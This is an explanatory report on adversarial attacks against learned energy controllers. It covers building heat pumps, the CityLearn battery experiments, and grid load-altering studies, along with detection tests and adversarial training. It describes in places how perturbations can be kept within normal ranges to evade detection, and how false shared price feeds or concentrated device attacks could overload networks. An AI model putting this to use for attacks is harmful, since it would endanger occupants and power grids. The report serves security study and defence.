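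### Why a good policy can be badly wrong nearby

Because training aims at a high average reward, a policy can perform well in normal use even if its largest error is big.

Li and colleagues constructed an extreme example in which the function that scores each action, as in a DQN, is correct almost everywhere but has very narrow errors spaced less than ε apart. Its average error is tiny because the errors cover almost none of the range, yet an attacker can reach one from nearly every state. If the largest error is also small, the vulnerable states in the same example shrink to a band roughly 2ε wide around the point where the best action changes. The usual DQN training objective is an average, so minimizing it does not guarantee that the largest error is small. Li and colleagues proved that such functions exist, but this does not mean that training normally produces them.

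A building controller's network can have many errors that normal observations don't reveal, because many of its inputs move together. In Broda-Milian and colleagues' controller, 16 of the 31 inputs are outdoor temperature, humidity and two measures of sunlight, each for the present and for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. Sunny afternoons tend to be warm, and there is no sunlight at midnight, so real observations cover only a small part of the possible combinations. Projected gradient descent changes each input separately, so it can raise the temperature forecast for 6 hours ahead while lowering the one for 12, or add a little sunlight at night. Each change is small, but the combination may never have appeared in the network's training data.

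Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data, and the correct response gives them a combined weight of 0.2. A network with weights of 0.1 and 0.1 fits the data perfectly, but so does one with weights of 2.1 and −1.9, and more data in which the inputs are equal cannot distinguish them. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.03 can shift the first network's action by at most 0.006, but can shift the second's by 0.12 by raising one input and lowering the other.

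Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that training can leave a network whose decision a small change of input can overturn. They studied simple classifiers whose training data vary only in some directions. Training changes the weights only along those directions, so the weights keep their random starting values in all the others. The network can then be highly sensitive to input changes that never occur in the data. Starting with smaller weights, or penalizing large weights during training, reduced this sensitivity.

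The proof does not apply directly to a building controller, because the result that a small change flips the classifier's answer requires more than 200 unused directions, even for a network with two hidden units, and the battery controller has only 31 inputs. Weather inputs are also correlated but do not fully determine one another. The battery experiments do provide some direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs matter. When Broda-Milian and colleagues kept every altered input within its normal range, the damage from one attack fell by more than a third, so part of its effect had depended on abnormal values, such as negative sunlight.

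A network's largest error can be limited if it imitates a known controller. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) derives a limit for imitations of MPC from the largest error on the training data and the slopes of the MPC law and the network. As an input moves away from a training point, the error cannot grow faster than the sum of the two slopes, so a large gap in the training data permits a large error. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives conditions under which a smooth network is certain to stay within a chosen error.

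For networks made of straight-line pieces, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) gives a method for computing the largest error exactly, and describes this error as unlikely in practice to occur exactly where it does the most harm. That is reasonable for accidental errors but much less so when an attacker searches for such places. A more basic problem is that policies trained by reinforcement learning usually have no known optimal law to imitate, so δ is unknown.

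### Can a short list of actions help?

When a policy picks the highest-scoring action from a finite set, a small change in the observation changes the chosen action only if another action then scores highest. Suppose the best action leads by 0.5 and an attack can shift each score by at most 0.186. Even if the best action's score falls and its closest rival's rises by that much, the gap shrinks by only 0.372, so the policy still picks the same action. In a continuous policy, the same shift would immediately change the action by 0.186, and could do so at every time step.

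A DQN chooses the power level with the highest score, so a small change of input doesn't affect its decision unless another level's score becomes the highest. When that happens, a heat pump with five evenly spaced power levels changes its output by at least a quarter of full power. Wide gaps between the scores make such a switch less likely, but a heating policy may not have them. A single 15-minute step makes little difference to the long-run reward in a house that takes days to cool, so a DQN may score different power levels almost equally.

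The evidence is mixed on whether discrete actions make a policy more robust. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that a battery policy with discrete actions lost much less under attack than two continuous ones. But the Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked in 2017 all had discrete actions, and they failed under very small changes to their input. The DQN policies were the most vulnerable of the three types tested.

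Discrete actions can also make a policy look safer than it is. The chosen action is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives a naive gradient attack no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues got around this by converting the action scores into smooth probabilities when they computed the attack. The policy still chose the action with the highest score.

### The building follows its true state

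A changed action affects the building, whose next state produces the next observation. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally modeled this loop by extending the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward.

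A state-adversarial Markov decision process adds an adversary that can change what the policy observes. For each true state s, the set B(s) contains the false observations that the adversary may show the policy. The policy chooses its action from the false observation, but the next state and the reward depend on the true state and that action.

In the heat pump example, suppose the room is at 20 °C, it is 0 °C outside, and the adversary can add 0.5 °C to the reading. With the true reading, the policy would run the pump at full power, 8 kW, but with the false reading of 20.5 °C it delivers 6 kW. The house loses 4 kW at this temperature, so it warms by about 0.2 °C in the next hour instead of 0.4 °C. If the adversary keeps adding 0.5 °C to each new reading, the room settles near 20.5 °C instead of 21 °C. The error does not keep growing, because the false readings still rise and fall with the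 true temperature.

Ordinary models of noisy sensors assign fixed probabilities to the errors. This adversary instead picks the worst permitted error in each state, and it can plan ahead. For a fixed policy π, Zhang and colleagues proved that the lowest long-run reward the adversary can force, V, satisfies

V(s) = minimum over o′ in B(s) of the expected value of [ r + γ · V(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next true state after the action π(o′), and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The adversary therefore has its own control problem, which reinforcement learning can also solve. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training an adversary this way and training the policy. Zhang and colleagues also showed that there may be no single policy that is best in every state against its worst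 adversary.

They also proved a limit on the damage, but it is very loose. The limit is a constant multiplied by the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities. With a typical γ of 0.99, the constant is 19,802 times the largest possible one-step reward. No attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 200 times the largest one-step reward, so the limit is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 1%. If a policy always takes its highest-scoring action, any perturbation that changes the choice makes the difference 100%, so the limit is useless.

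Their experiments better demonstrate what planning ahead adds. In one, a simulated walking robot received 17 inputs, about as many as a building controller, and the budget was 0.05. The robot scored 4,620 without interference and 4,480 under random noise. An attack that changed the action as much as possible at every step lowered the score to 4,469, hardly more damage than the noise did. An attack guided by an estimate of long-run reward lowered it to 914. The gap between the two attacks varies by task, since the one that only maximised the change in action halved the score of a simulated hopping robot. Both robots can fall after a few badly timed movements, whereas a house changes temperature over hours, so these results can't be used to predict how much an attack would affect a building.

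## When does a wrong decision waste energy or make a room unsafe?

The harm from a wrong decision depends mainly on how long it lasts and how quickly the building responds. A wrong 15-minute shutdown cools the example house by only 0.1 °C, but six hours without heat on a day at 0 °C would cool it from 21 °C to about 18.6 °C.

### How errors add up

Let e be the error in the heat delivered, and x the resulting error in room temperature. Subtracting the heat balance of the undisturbed house from that of the disturbed one leaves

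C · dx/dt = e − H · x

If e stays constant, the solution is

x = (e/H) · (1 − exp(−t/τ))

where τ = C/H is the time constant, 50 hours in this house. Suppose the policy always delivers 2 kW too little. The room is 0.05 °C too cold after 15 minutes, 1.1 °C after six hours and 3.8 °C after a day, and it eventually settles 10 °C too cold. If the policy instead alternates between 2 kW too little and 2 kW too much at every step, the room never strays by more than about 0.05 °C. Random sensor noise does little damage for the same reason. An attacker who wants a cold house has to push the same way for hours.

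That calculation assumes the heating error continues, but as the room cools, an accurate sensor will show the drop in temperature and most policies will turn the heat back up. To keep the error going, the attacker has to falsify the room temperature reading too, or find a policy that relies more on its other inputs.

A constant sensor error makes the controller hold the house at the wrong temperature. If the sensor reads 1 °C low, a controller that aims for 21 °C warms the house to 22 °C, which takes just under three hours at full power, and then keeps it there. The house now needs 4.4 kW of heat instead of 4.2 kW, or 4.8% more. This uses an extra 1.6 kWh of electricity a day until somebody finds the error. Over a 150-day heating season, that is 240 kWh, worth $24 at 10 cents per kWh.

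Heating at the wrong hours can raise the bill even if the room stays between 20 and 22 °C. Suppose a false price forecast makes the policy run the pump at full power through the three expensive evening hours instead of storing heat in the afternoon. The pump then uses 8 kWh at 30 cents per kWh instead of 10, which adds $1.60 to that evening's bill.

The mistake that would waste the most energy in this house is switching to electric backup heating, which produces one unit of heat per unit of electricity instead of three. Power use would triple from 1.4 to 4.2 kW. A full day of this would waste 67 kWh, as much as the faulty sensor wastes in six weeks.

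Backup heating can start without anyone commanding it. Some earlier field trials turned heating or cooling on and off by sending the thermostat very high or very low setpoints. Mulayim and colleagues could not do this in Indiana, because a large jump in the setpoint would have started the backup heater. A temperature reading several degrees too low could also start it on any thermostat that uses backup heating when the room seems far too cold. The occupants would stay comfortable and might not notice until they saw the bill.

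### How long there is to notice

With no heat and 0 °C outside, the example house takes 7.7 hours to cool from 21 to 18 °C. If the heating fails at 11 p.m., the occupants wake up to a house that is chilly but not dangerous. At −10 °C outside, the same drop takes about five hours. A light building with a time constant of 10 hours, such as a site office with thin walls, would cool that much in an hour and a half at 0 °C.

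Other spaces respond faster still. The figures below are illustrative, like those of the house.

| Space | Failure | Effect of one wrong 15-minute step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example house | Heating off, 0 °C outside | 0.1 °C cooler |
| Light building, time constant 10 hours | Heating off, 0 °C outside | 0.5 °C cooler |
| Classroom of 200 m³ with 25 people | Ventilation off | CO2 up by about 560 parts per million |
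| Server room with 20 kW of equipment | Cooling off | 5 °C warmer |

The server room warms quickly because its equipment keeps producing heat while the room and its contents absorb only 1 kWh per degree, a tenth of what the house does. In the classroom, the air is the only store. A cleanroom allows even less time. It keeps dust out by holding its air at a slightly higher pressure than the rooms around it, and that difference can vanish within seconds if the supply fan slows down. A policy that acts every 15 minutes can cause a serious problem in these rooms with one wrong decision, but in a heavy house it would take many in a row.

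### Comfort and health

People tolerate short interruptions well. In the pilot described in *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026), an outside controller blocked heat pumps and water heaters at certain times, and no participant reported unwanted temperature changes in the final survey. This is reassuring, but it also means that occupants are unlikely to notice short errors. They do notice longer ones, as the complaints in the Indiana trial showed.

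The World Health Organization (WHO, 2018) strongly recommends keeping homes warm enough to protect residents' health. It gives 18 °C, the usual reference point, as a safe indoor temperature for the general population in cold seasons. Older people, children and people with chronic illnesses may need warmer rooms. The evidence does not establish exactly where harm begins, so 18 °C is not a sharp limit.

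The studies behind the recommendation mostly concern people who live in cold homes rather than people whose heating failed for a night. One Scottish study that WHO cites found that residents of homes heated to less than 18 °C were more likely to have high blood pressure, and that the odds were nearly five times as high below 16 °C. A British study found a much weaker association, with blood pressure 0.5 mmHg lower for each extra degree. A lasting sensor error therefore resembles the studied conditions more closely than a brief shutdown does, even if the shutdown makes the room colder.

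A small error in the room sensor alone is unlikely to take a warm house below 18 °C. With a 5% perturbation budget, the reading can be 0.5 °C too high, so a controller that correctly aims for 21 °C would leave the room at 20.5 °C. The reading would have to be 3 °C too high for the room to fall to 18 °C. However, a policy that overreacts to small changes could let the temperature fall further.

Households that already keep their rooms near 18 °C to save money have no margin either. WHO notes that people with low incomes are more likely to live in cold, often poorly insulated homes. If the example house lost heat twice as fast, its time constant would be 25 hours, and it would cool from 21 to 18 °C in under four hours during an outage.

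There is no agreed upper limit. For its review of hot homes, WHO used a cut-off of 24 °C because an earlier working group had found no demonstrable risk to healthy, sedentary people between 18 and 24 °C. The cut-off is therefore the top of a range believed safe rather than a known danger threshold. If an attack held the example heat pump at full power when it was 0 °C outside, the house would pass 24 °C after almost nine hours. Most occupants would open a window well before the heat became dangerous, but a bedridden person might not be able to.

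When ventilation is too low, air in a full room becomes stale within an hour, and accurate CO2 readings show this. Damp builds up more slowly. WHO warns that too little airflow raises indoor humidity and encourages mould, which is associated with asthma and respiratory infections. A policy that ventilates slightly too little all winter would create these damp conditions while saving energy.

### Pipes and compressors

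Pipes freeze only after a long outage in hard frost. At −10 °C outside, the rooms of the example house would take 57 hours to cool to 0 °C, but pipes in outer walls are colder than the rooms. If a pipe sits where the temperature is halfway between indoors and outdoors, it reaches 0 °C after about 22 hours, while the rooms are still at 10 °C. A two-day outage in such weather, the length of the one Dragos reported in Lviv, could therefore burst pipes in a house where people could still bear to stay.

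Frequent switching can damage a compressor while hardly affecting room temperature. Suppose an attacker makes an on/off policy start and stop the heat pump at alternate 15-minute steps. The pump delivers 4 kW on average, close to the 4.2 kW the house needs. After a day, the room is about 0.4 °C cooler and the electricity bill has barely changed. But the compressor has started 48 times, compared with about five under a thermostat that lets the room vary between 20.5 and 21.5 °C.

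Each start strains the motor and bearings more than steady running does, so frequent starts shorten the compressor's life. The damage from 48 starts a day would depend on the machine, and a variable-speed compressor could slow down instead of stopping. A test that records only temperature and energy would miss the attack, which is a good reason to count starts as well. The limit of two decisions an hour in the Madrid trial would halve the maximum to 24 starts a day.

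### From one house to the power grid

Heat pumps can endanger the power grid when many switch at the same time. A single pump makes no difference to the grid, and neither do a million that switch at different times. Normally some pumps are running while others are off, so a thousand example houses at 0 °C draw about 1.4 MW in total. If all the pumps run at once, they draw 2.7 MW.

Switching everything off also causes a peak in load later. If the thousand houses get no heat for two hours, each cools by about 0.8 °C. When the heating returns, all the pumps run at full power for roughly two hours to catch up, and the load is almost double the usual.

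Controllers can synchronise without an attacker. Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, simulated a rural German network in which one 250 kVA transformer supplies 99 connections. When 30% of these had an electric car, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels, and each car and heat pump was scheduled to minimise its own cost against the same electricity price, demand concentrated in the cheapest hours. In a winter week, the load on the transformer peaked at 253% of its rated capacity, compared with 78.5% when cars charged at random times and heat pumps followed the demand for heat. The voltage also fell below the permitted range at the far end of the network.

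These percentages come from a stress test in which Hein and colleagues deliberately gave every household a heat pump far larger than it needed, which exaggerates the peak. Electric cars also caused much of the load. Still, the simulation shows that decisions that suit each house can be bad for the street as a whole. Central scheduling to minimise the peak brought it down to 37.9%, the same as with no cars or heat pumps. Adding a time-varying grid fee mostly moved the peak to the hours when the fee was lower.

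This makes shared price feeds a plausible target. If thousands of controllers receive the same false price, they may all choose the same hour. The study did not simulate this, however, and *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (2025) found milder effects in simulated attacks on household devices. Attackers who took over all of one manufacturer's devices changed transformer loads by up to 0.182 MW, without causing problematic conditions in the local grid. The 2025 paper recommends tests on models of real networks before relying on this result.

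### Could it cause a blackout?

Across a country, electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. A sudden rise in demand slows the generators and lowers the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Extra demand can also overload a power line. When that line disconnects, its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then fail too.

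*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who controls many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters. In the most alarming result, raising demand by only 1% (210 MW) in a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak set off a chain of 263 line failures that cut off 86% of the load. An attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners at 1 kW each to raise demand that much.

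The same 1% rise in a model of the Polish grid in 2004 caused one line failure and no outage. A 10% rise caused only 11 line failures, but these cut off 46% of the load. Soltan and colleagues think the 2008 model fared worse partly because more of its lines were already heavily loaded. They acknowledge that they did not fully model the grid's own protections, so their cascades may be the worst case.

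*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) added those protections to a model of a large North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes. The model included automatic load shedding, which disconnects selected customers when the frequency drops, and the delay before an overloaded line disconnects. The earlier cascade model removed overloaded lines at once, but real lines can carry too much power for a while.

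With these additions, a 1% rise in demand triggered no protection. A 10% rise, equivalent to more than eight million air conditioners, made the grid shed 5% of its load, after which it stabilised. A 30% rise pushed parts of the grid to different frequencies, and a 30% fall disconnected a quarter of generation. Neither caused a complete blackout.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that the 2008 Polish model represents a properly run grid. Operators have to keep the grid working if any single component fails, a rule known as N-1 security. Texas, for example, holds at least 2,700 MW in reserve against the loss of large nuclear units, nearly 4% of its peak demand. This is a strong objection to the 1% figure, but it offers less reassurance in general, because the simulated attacks spread the extra load evenly and customers disconnected to protect the grid still lose power.

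Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, tested the assumption that attacks are spread evenly across the grid, using a 39-node model of the New England grid. They confirmed that protections absorb most evenly spread attacks, but attacks concentrated in the weakest parts of the grid often blacked out the whole model. A concentrated attack requires current knowledge of the grid and many devices in the right places. Goodridge, Lakshminarayana and Zocca (2023), in *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids*, likewise treated damaging attacks as rare events and needed a special sampling method to find them.

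*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) estimates how large a sudden rise in Great Britain's electricity demand would have to be to trigger automatic load shedding. In a model with about 40 GW of demand, the threshold was 1,027 MW, or 2.6%. Adding 500 MW of fast-responding batteries raised it to 1,541 MW. Both figures mark the start of controlled disconnections, not a national blackout.

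On a day at 0 °C, switching every example heat pump from its average power to full power adds about 1.3 kW per house. Reaching 1,027 MW would take about 810,000 houses, or 370,000 if the attacker could trigger backup heating instead. Both are large numbers for one country. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work on demand attacks for assuming that attackers already control millions of devices. It found that, in a model of Oahu's grid, attackers could do serious damage with far fewer devices by using solar inverters that are actually exposed to the internet.

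False readings are also poorly suited to producing a sudden jump in electricity demand. Each heat pump responds only when its controller next makes a decision, and the response depends on its own room temperature and forecasts. If those decisions are spread over 15 minutes, generators have time to adjust. The risk is greater if all the controllers act on the hour, when prices change. A local overload therefore seems much more plausible than a national blackout, but no study described here has simulated false readings in a large fleet of learned controllers.

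### What independent safety devices still prevent

A bad policy alone can't cause many of the worst outcomes for a single building, because other devices can override it. Suppose the example house has a separate thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room falls below 16 °C. If it were 0 °C outside and the policy never turned on the heating, the thermostat would do so after 13.6 hours, well before the pipes were at risk. The house would be uncomfortable, and too cold for a frail occupant, but it wouldn't get any colder.

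This works only if the thermostat has its own sensor and its own way to start the heat. If it shares a sensor with the policy and that sensor reads 3 °C too high, the heat won't start until the room falls to 13 °C. If it sends its request through the same controller as the policy, an intruder who has taken over that controller can block the request.

Equipment limits offer similar protection. A timer in the heat pump that enforces a minimum rest between starts can block rapid cycling whatever the policy outputs, and a pressure switch can stop a compressor before it damages itself. A lockout can keep backup heating off in mild weather, but it may fail if it relies on a false outdoor temperature. Server rooms need temperature alarms and cut-outs that act within minutes, because a policy that makes a decision every 15 minutes may respond too late. Software guards designed for learned policies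 can add narrower limits, but they usually depend on the same readings as the policy.

None of these devices would stop a sensor error of 1 °C from wasting electricity, because the house would stay well within every limit. They would not stop a coordinated attack on the grid either. Each heat pump could start at a permitted time, run at a permitted power and keep its rooms comfortable, while together the pumps overheated the local transformer.

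## What happened when learned energy controllers were attacked in simulation?

The most detailed attack experiments on a learned energy controller, by Broda-Milian and colleagues, targeted a policy that decides when to charge and discharge the battery of a single house. The policy does not control heating or cooling, so the experiments measured electricity use and load on the grid but could not measure discomfort.

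### One house and its battery

The house is simulated in CityLearn, which researchers use to compare controllers for buildings. Its weather, electricity use and solar generation come from a Californian study of homes with solar panels. Each run simulates a year, and the policy acts once an hour. An action of 0.25 adds a quarter of the battery's capacity over the next hour, and −0.10 removes a tenth, according to *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), the thesis behind the attack study.

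The 16 weather inputs are about half of what the policy receives. Six more encode the time, and four give the electricity price now and 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. The other five are the carbon intensity of grid electricity, the house's demand, its solar generation, the battery's charge, and the net electricity drawn from the grid.

Broda-Milian and colleagues attacked three types of policy. The first, trained with PPO, chose from 20 separate actions ("discrete PPO" below). The other two, one trained with PPO and one with SAC, could choose any value between full discharge and full charge.

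The simulator divides each measure by its value for the same house without a battery, so a score of 1 means the battery brings no benefit. Without an attack, the discrete PPO scored 0.88 for electricity bought from the grid. If the house bought 5,000 kWh a year without a battery (an invented figure), it would buy 4,400 kWh with one. The saving comes from storing solar power that the house would otherwise export. The study also scores the average daily peak in demand and "ramping", the sum of the hour-to-hour changes in demand.

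### Changing nearly every action

The first two attacks were white-box and only had to make the discrete PPO choose a different action. One searched for an input change of at most 0.07 that would do this. The other searched for the smallest change that would alter the action, with no fixed limit.

The attacks changed about 99% of the policy's actions over the year, but the house still bought less electricity than it would have without a battery. Its purchases rose only from 0.88 of the no-battery amount to 0.91 in one case and 0.93 in the other. For a house that would buy 5,000 kWh a year without a battery, that is an extra 150 to 250 kWh a year.

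The damage was small because each of the 20 actions differs from the next by only about a tenth of the battery's capacity. The easiest wrong action for an attack to cause is often a neighbouring one, so the battery might charge by 40% of its capacity instead of 50%, and the policy can make up the difference an hour later.

Broda-Milian also tried attacking only half of the hours, chosen using the policy's own estimates of future reward. This did not do notably more damage than attacking at random times, probably because a battery, unlike the walking robots described earlier, has few moments when one wrong decision is disastrous.

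### Forcing the worst action

To find out how bad an attack could get, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a second policy with the reward reversed, so that it learned to use the battery as wastefully as possible. Each hour, this policy chose an action, and the attack altered the victim controller's observation until the controller chose the same action.

Electricity use rose to 3.27, nearly four times its normal level. The average daily peak rose from 0.89 to 2.93, and ramping from 1.09 to 17.46.

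For the 5,000 kWh house, the electricity figure would mean buying 16,350 kWh a year, more than a battery could use up. However, the score includes all the electricity the house buys and does not subtract what it sends back. Presumably the battery repeatedly charged from the grid and discharged into it. The cost to the owner would depend on what the supplier pays for exported electricity, but the local network would be strained either way.

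This attack was also easy to spot, because its changes were about ten times as large as those of the earlier attacks and altered temperature readings by several degrees every hour. When Broda-Milian tried to force the worst action within a limited budget, the attack failed and the costs hardly changed. The 3.27 is therefore an estimate of what someone with nearly free control of the inputs could do, and is poor evidence about the effect of small errors.

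### Reversing the decision

Broda-Milian and colleagues then looked for an attack that does real damage but needs only small changes. Their "bifurcation method" tries to turn charging into discharging, or the reverse, regardless of the exact action.

If a continuous policy outputs 0.4, it will charge the battery by 40% of its capacity. A direct attack tries to move the output away from 0.4 in either direction, so 0.6 is as good as 0.2. The reversal attack gives the network a second output that is always the negative of the first, here −0.4, and tries to make it larger than the first. This always pushes the action down towards zero and, if the budget allows, into discharging.

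For the discrete PPO, the attack compares the highest score among the charging actions with the highest score among the discharging actions, then tries to make the lower one exceed the other. In both cases, the attack searches using projected gradient descent.

The table gives the scores for all these attacks. Lower is better, and 1 is the house without a battery.

| Policy | Attack | Electricity | Daily peak | Ramping |
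| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete PPO | None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Discrete PPO | Any different action, budget up to 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Discrete PPO | Any different action, smallest change | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Discrete PPO | Worst action, no fixed limit | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |
| Discrete PPO | Direct, budget 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Discrete PPO | Reversal, budget 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 |
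| SAC | Direct, budget 0.05 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| SAC | Reversal, budget 0.05 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 |

With a budget of 0.05, the reversal attack flipped the SAC policy's decision in 95.7% of hours, compared with 27% for the direct attack. The policy's electricity score rose to 1.24, which is worse than having no battery. The discrete PPO policy was much less vulnerable to the reversal attack, which flipped its decision in 26.1% of hours. Its electricity score was 0.96, still a small saving.

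These figures probably overstate what small errors can do. The simulator scales two inputs, solar generation and net electricity use, differently from the rest, so a uniform budget of 0.05 allowed changes to them many times larger than their actual values. The attack could also use impossible values such as negative sunlight.

### An attack designed to escape notice

Broda-Milian and colleagues next restricted the reversal attack so that its false observations looked plausible. They cut the budget to 0.03, left the time and solar generation inputs unchanged, allowed only a tiny change to net electricity use, and kept every input within its normal range. For an outdoor temperature that normally ranges from −10 to 30 °C, a budget of 0.03 allows a change of up to 1.2 °C.

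This is the adversarial regret that the restricted attack caused, on the same scale as before:

| Measure | Discrete PPO | Continuous PPO | SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Daily peak | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Ramping | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.123 |

In the 5,000 kWh house, the attack would add 425 kWh a year under SAC ($85 at 20 cents per kWh) and 125 kWh under the discrete PPO ($25). If each policy normally saves about 12%, the attack would cancel roughly 70% of the saving for SAC, 87% for the continuous PPO and 21% for the discrete PPO.

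Comparing the two PPO policies gives the best evidence that the discrete actions themselves helped, because both use the same training algorithm and the discrete one lost only a quarter as much on electricity. The comparison is imperfect because the continuous PPO needed a different reward and 80 times as many training episodes to reach similar performance. The table also gives a single figure for each policy, with no error range, so it is unclear how much another training run would change the result.

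The discrete PPO's advantage also depends on the measure. It did slightly worse than SAC on ramping, as expected, since a policy with 20 actions has to jump whenever its decision changes. An operator worried about abrupt swings in demand would gain little from discrete actions, at least against this attack.

The most worrying result for the grid is that SAC's daily peak rose by 0.273, which is more than a quarter of the average daily peak of the house without a battery. The attack caused this rise without using obviously false readings.

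### Could anyone detect it?

Broda-Milian and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that measures how different two sets of data are, to test whether an attack is visible in the records. A test based on this statistic estimates whether both sets could have come from the same source. The researchers applied it to a whole year of observations at once, so it does not identify individual false readings.

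The researchers first needed to know how much normal data differ from one another. Comparing one month with the next gave a significant difference because the weather had changed, and even splitting the year into odd and even hours gave one. They solved this by putting 12 random hours of each day in one set and the other 12 in a second, and repeated the split 100 times to get a normal range.

The restricted attack on SAC passed easily. Its false observations differed less from the true ones than the two sets in any of the 100 normal pairs differed from each other. Of the attacks on the discrete PPO that also passed, the most harmful raised electricity use by only 3%.

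The attack failed a second test, based on how much each input changed from hour to hour. The discrepancy was 0.0035, more than four times the highest value for normal data, and the estimated probability that the attacked and normal data had the same source was zero. The attack calculates each false observation separately, so it may add a degree to the outdoor temperature at noon and subtract one at 1 p.m. Under attack, outdoor temperature and total electricity use varied about 1.5 times as much from hour to hour as they normally do.

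This is less useful to a defender than it sounds, because the test compared the false data with the true data for the same year, which a real defender does not have. A defender would have to compare against the previous year's data instead, and a new electric car or a mild winter can also make the current year look unusual. Individual false readings were much harder to detect, since 97.6% of the hour-to-hour changes stayed within the normal range. An attacker who wants to cause a single peak in demand may need only a few false readings.

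The attack was also not designed to pass the second test. An attacker who knew about the test could limit how fast the errors change, though the attack would then presumably do less damage.

### Attacks without the network

All the attacks so far required a copy of the network. Broda-Milian and colleagues also tested a black-box attacker, who trains an imitation of the policy on recordings and uses it to compute the harmful changes.

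The attack uses the single-step fast gradient sign method rather than a longer search. Broda-Milian explains that a longer search exploits details of the imitation network, which differ from those of the real policy, so the resulting attack transfers less well.

With the reversal method and a budget of 0.05, this attack raised the discrete PPO's electricity use about as much as the white-box attack that reached 0.91. The attack needed a budget of about 0.13 to cancel the discrete PPO's whole saving, which would mean errors of more than 5 °C in the outdoor temperature in the example above. The SAC policy lost its saving at about 0.06 and the continuous PPO at about 0.05.

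Attacks with budgets above 0.03 were statistically detectable in this simulator, so all three figures are in the detectable range. The discrete PPO's figure is about four times that limit, but the continuous policies' figures are much closer to it. Denying the attacker a copy of the continuous policies protects them only weakly, particularly if nobody checks the data.

Random noise had no significant effect on costs at any size up to 0.2, so ordinary sensor noise is a minor problem for a battery like this one.

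Some attacks need neither the network's parameters nor an imitation of the network. *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response* (2021) uses particle swarm optimisation, a gradient-free search in which a group of candidate perturbations moves step by step towards the most harmful ones found so far. Demand response means shifting electricity use to suit the grid, as the CityLearn battery does.

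### What adversarial training gained and lost

Broda-Milian and colleagues also trained a discrete PPO in alternation with a learned adversary. The adversary could make far larger changes than the earlier attacks, up to 16% of the normal range for outdoor temperature, 32% for the battery's charge and 52% for the electricity price.

Finding workable limits took some trial and error. In one of Broda-Milian's early runs, the adversary was so strong that the policy stopped using the battery altogether, which made it immune to false readings but useless. Smaller limits and longer turns for each side produced better policies.

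The final policy was almost unaffected by a learned adversary that was absent from its training. It also lost less than the ordinary policy under every other attack in the comparison. According to the thesis, this may be because the trained policy relied more on the time of day, which the adversary could not alter, and much less on the battery's charge and the house's current demand.

The trained policy performed worse in normal operation, buying more electricity than the ordinary policy without an attack. It also bought more under the attacks that only sought a different action. However, it did better on daily peaks and ramping during attacks, and under the imitation attack with the reversal method, its electricity use rose less than half as much as the ordinary policy's.

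Broda-Milian and colleagues do not recommend this training as a general defence against white-box attacks in CityLearn, though they think it could make sense for a large storage plant. This seems right for a single house, where protection against an attack that may never come does not justify a guaranteed loss every day. The case for it is stronger if thousands of houses run the same policy.

According to Broda-Milian and colleagues, Zeng, Qiu and Sun (2022) had already used the same approach with several buildings in CityLearn, defending a group of cooperating policies in one of the few other studies of attacks on buildings that respond to the needs of the grid.

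### Controllers of power networks

Policies that run electricity networks have less room for error, because small mistakes can overload a line or cause a blackout. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) attacked policies for two such tasks. One was to keep voltages and power flows within limits by adjusting generators and storage. The other came from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a competition in which a policy switches lines and reconnects substations to keep a simulated grid working.

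Their attacker doesn't have the network's parameters, but can ask the policy what it would do for any observation. To estimate the gradient, the attacker raises one input slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

gᵢ ≈ [ L(input i raised by h) − L(input i lowered by h) ] / 2h

L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the distance between the new action and the original one. The rest of the attack is projected gradient descent. For a policy with 31 inputs, each step would take 62 queries, which is easy if the attacker has a copy of the controller's software but harder with only recordings. In the experiments, finding a perturbation took less than half a second on average.

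Chen and colleagues tested the voltage task on a grid with 6 nodes and another with 39, using a budget of 0.05. On the larger grid, the attack lowered the average reward of a PPO policy from −2.91 to −15.44. The average reward fell from −1.42 to −8.21 for a second learned policy, trained with the A2C algorithm, and from −1.41 to −2.44 for MPC. The results varied widely between test cases, so the averages are only a rough guide.

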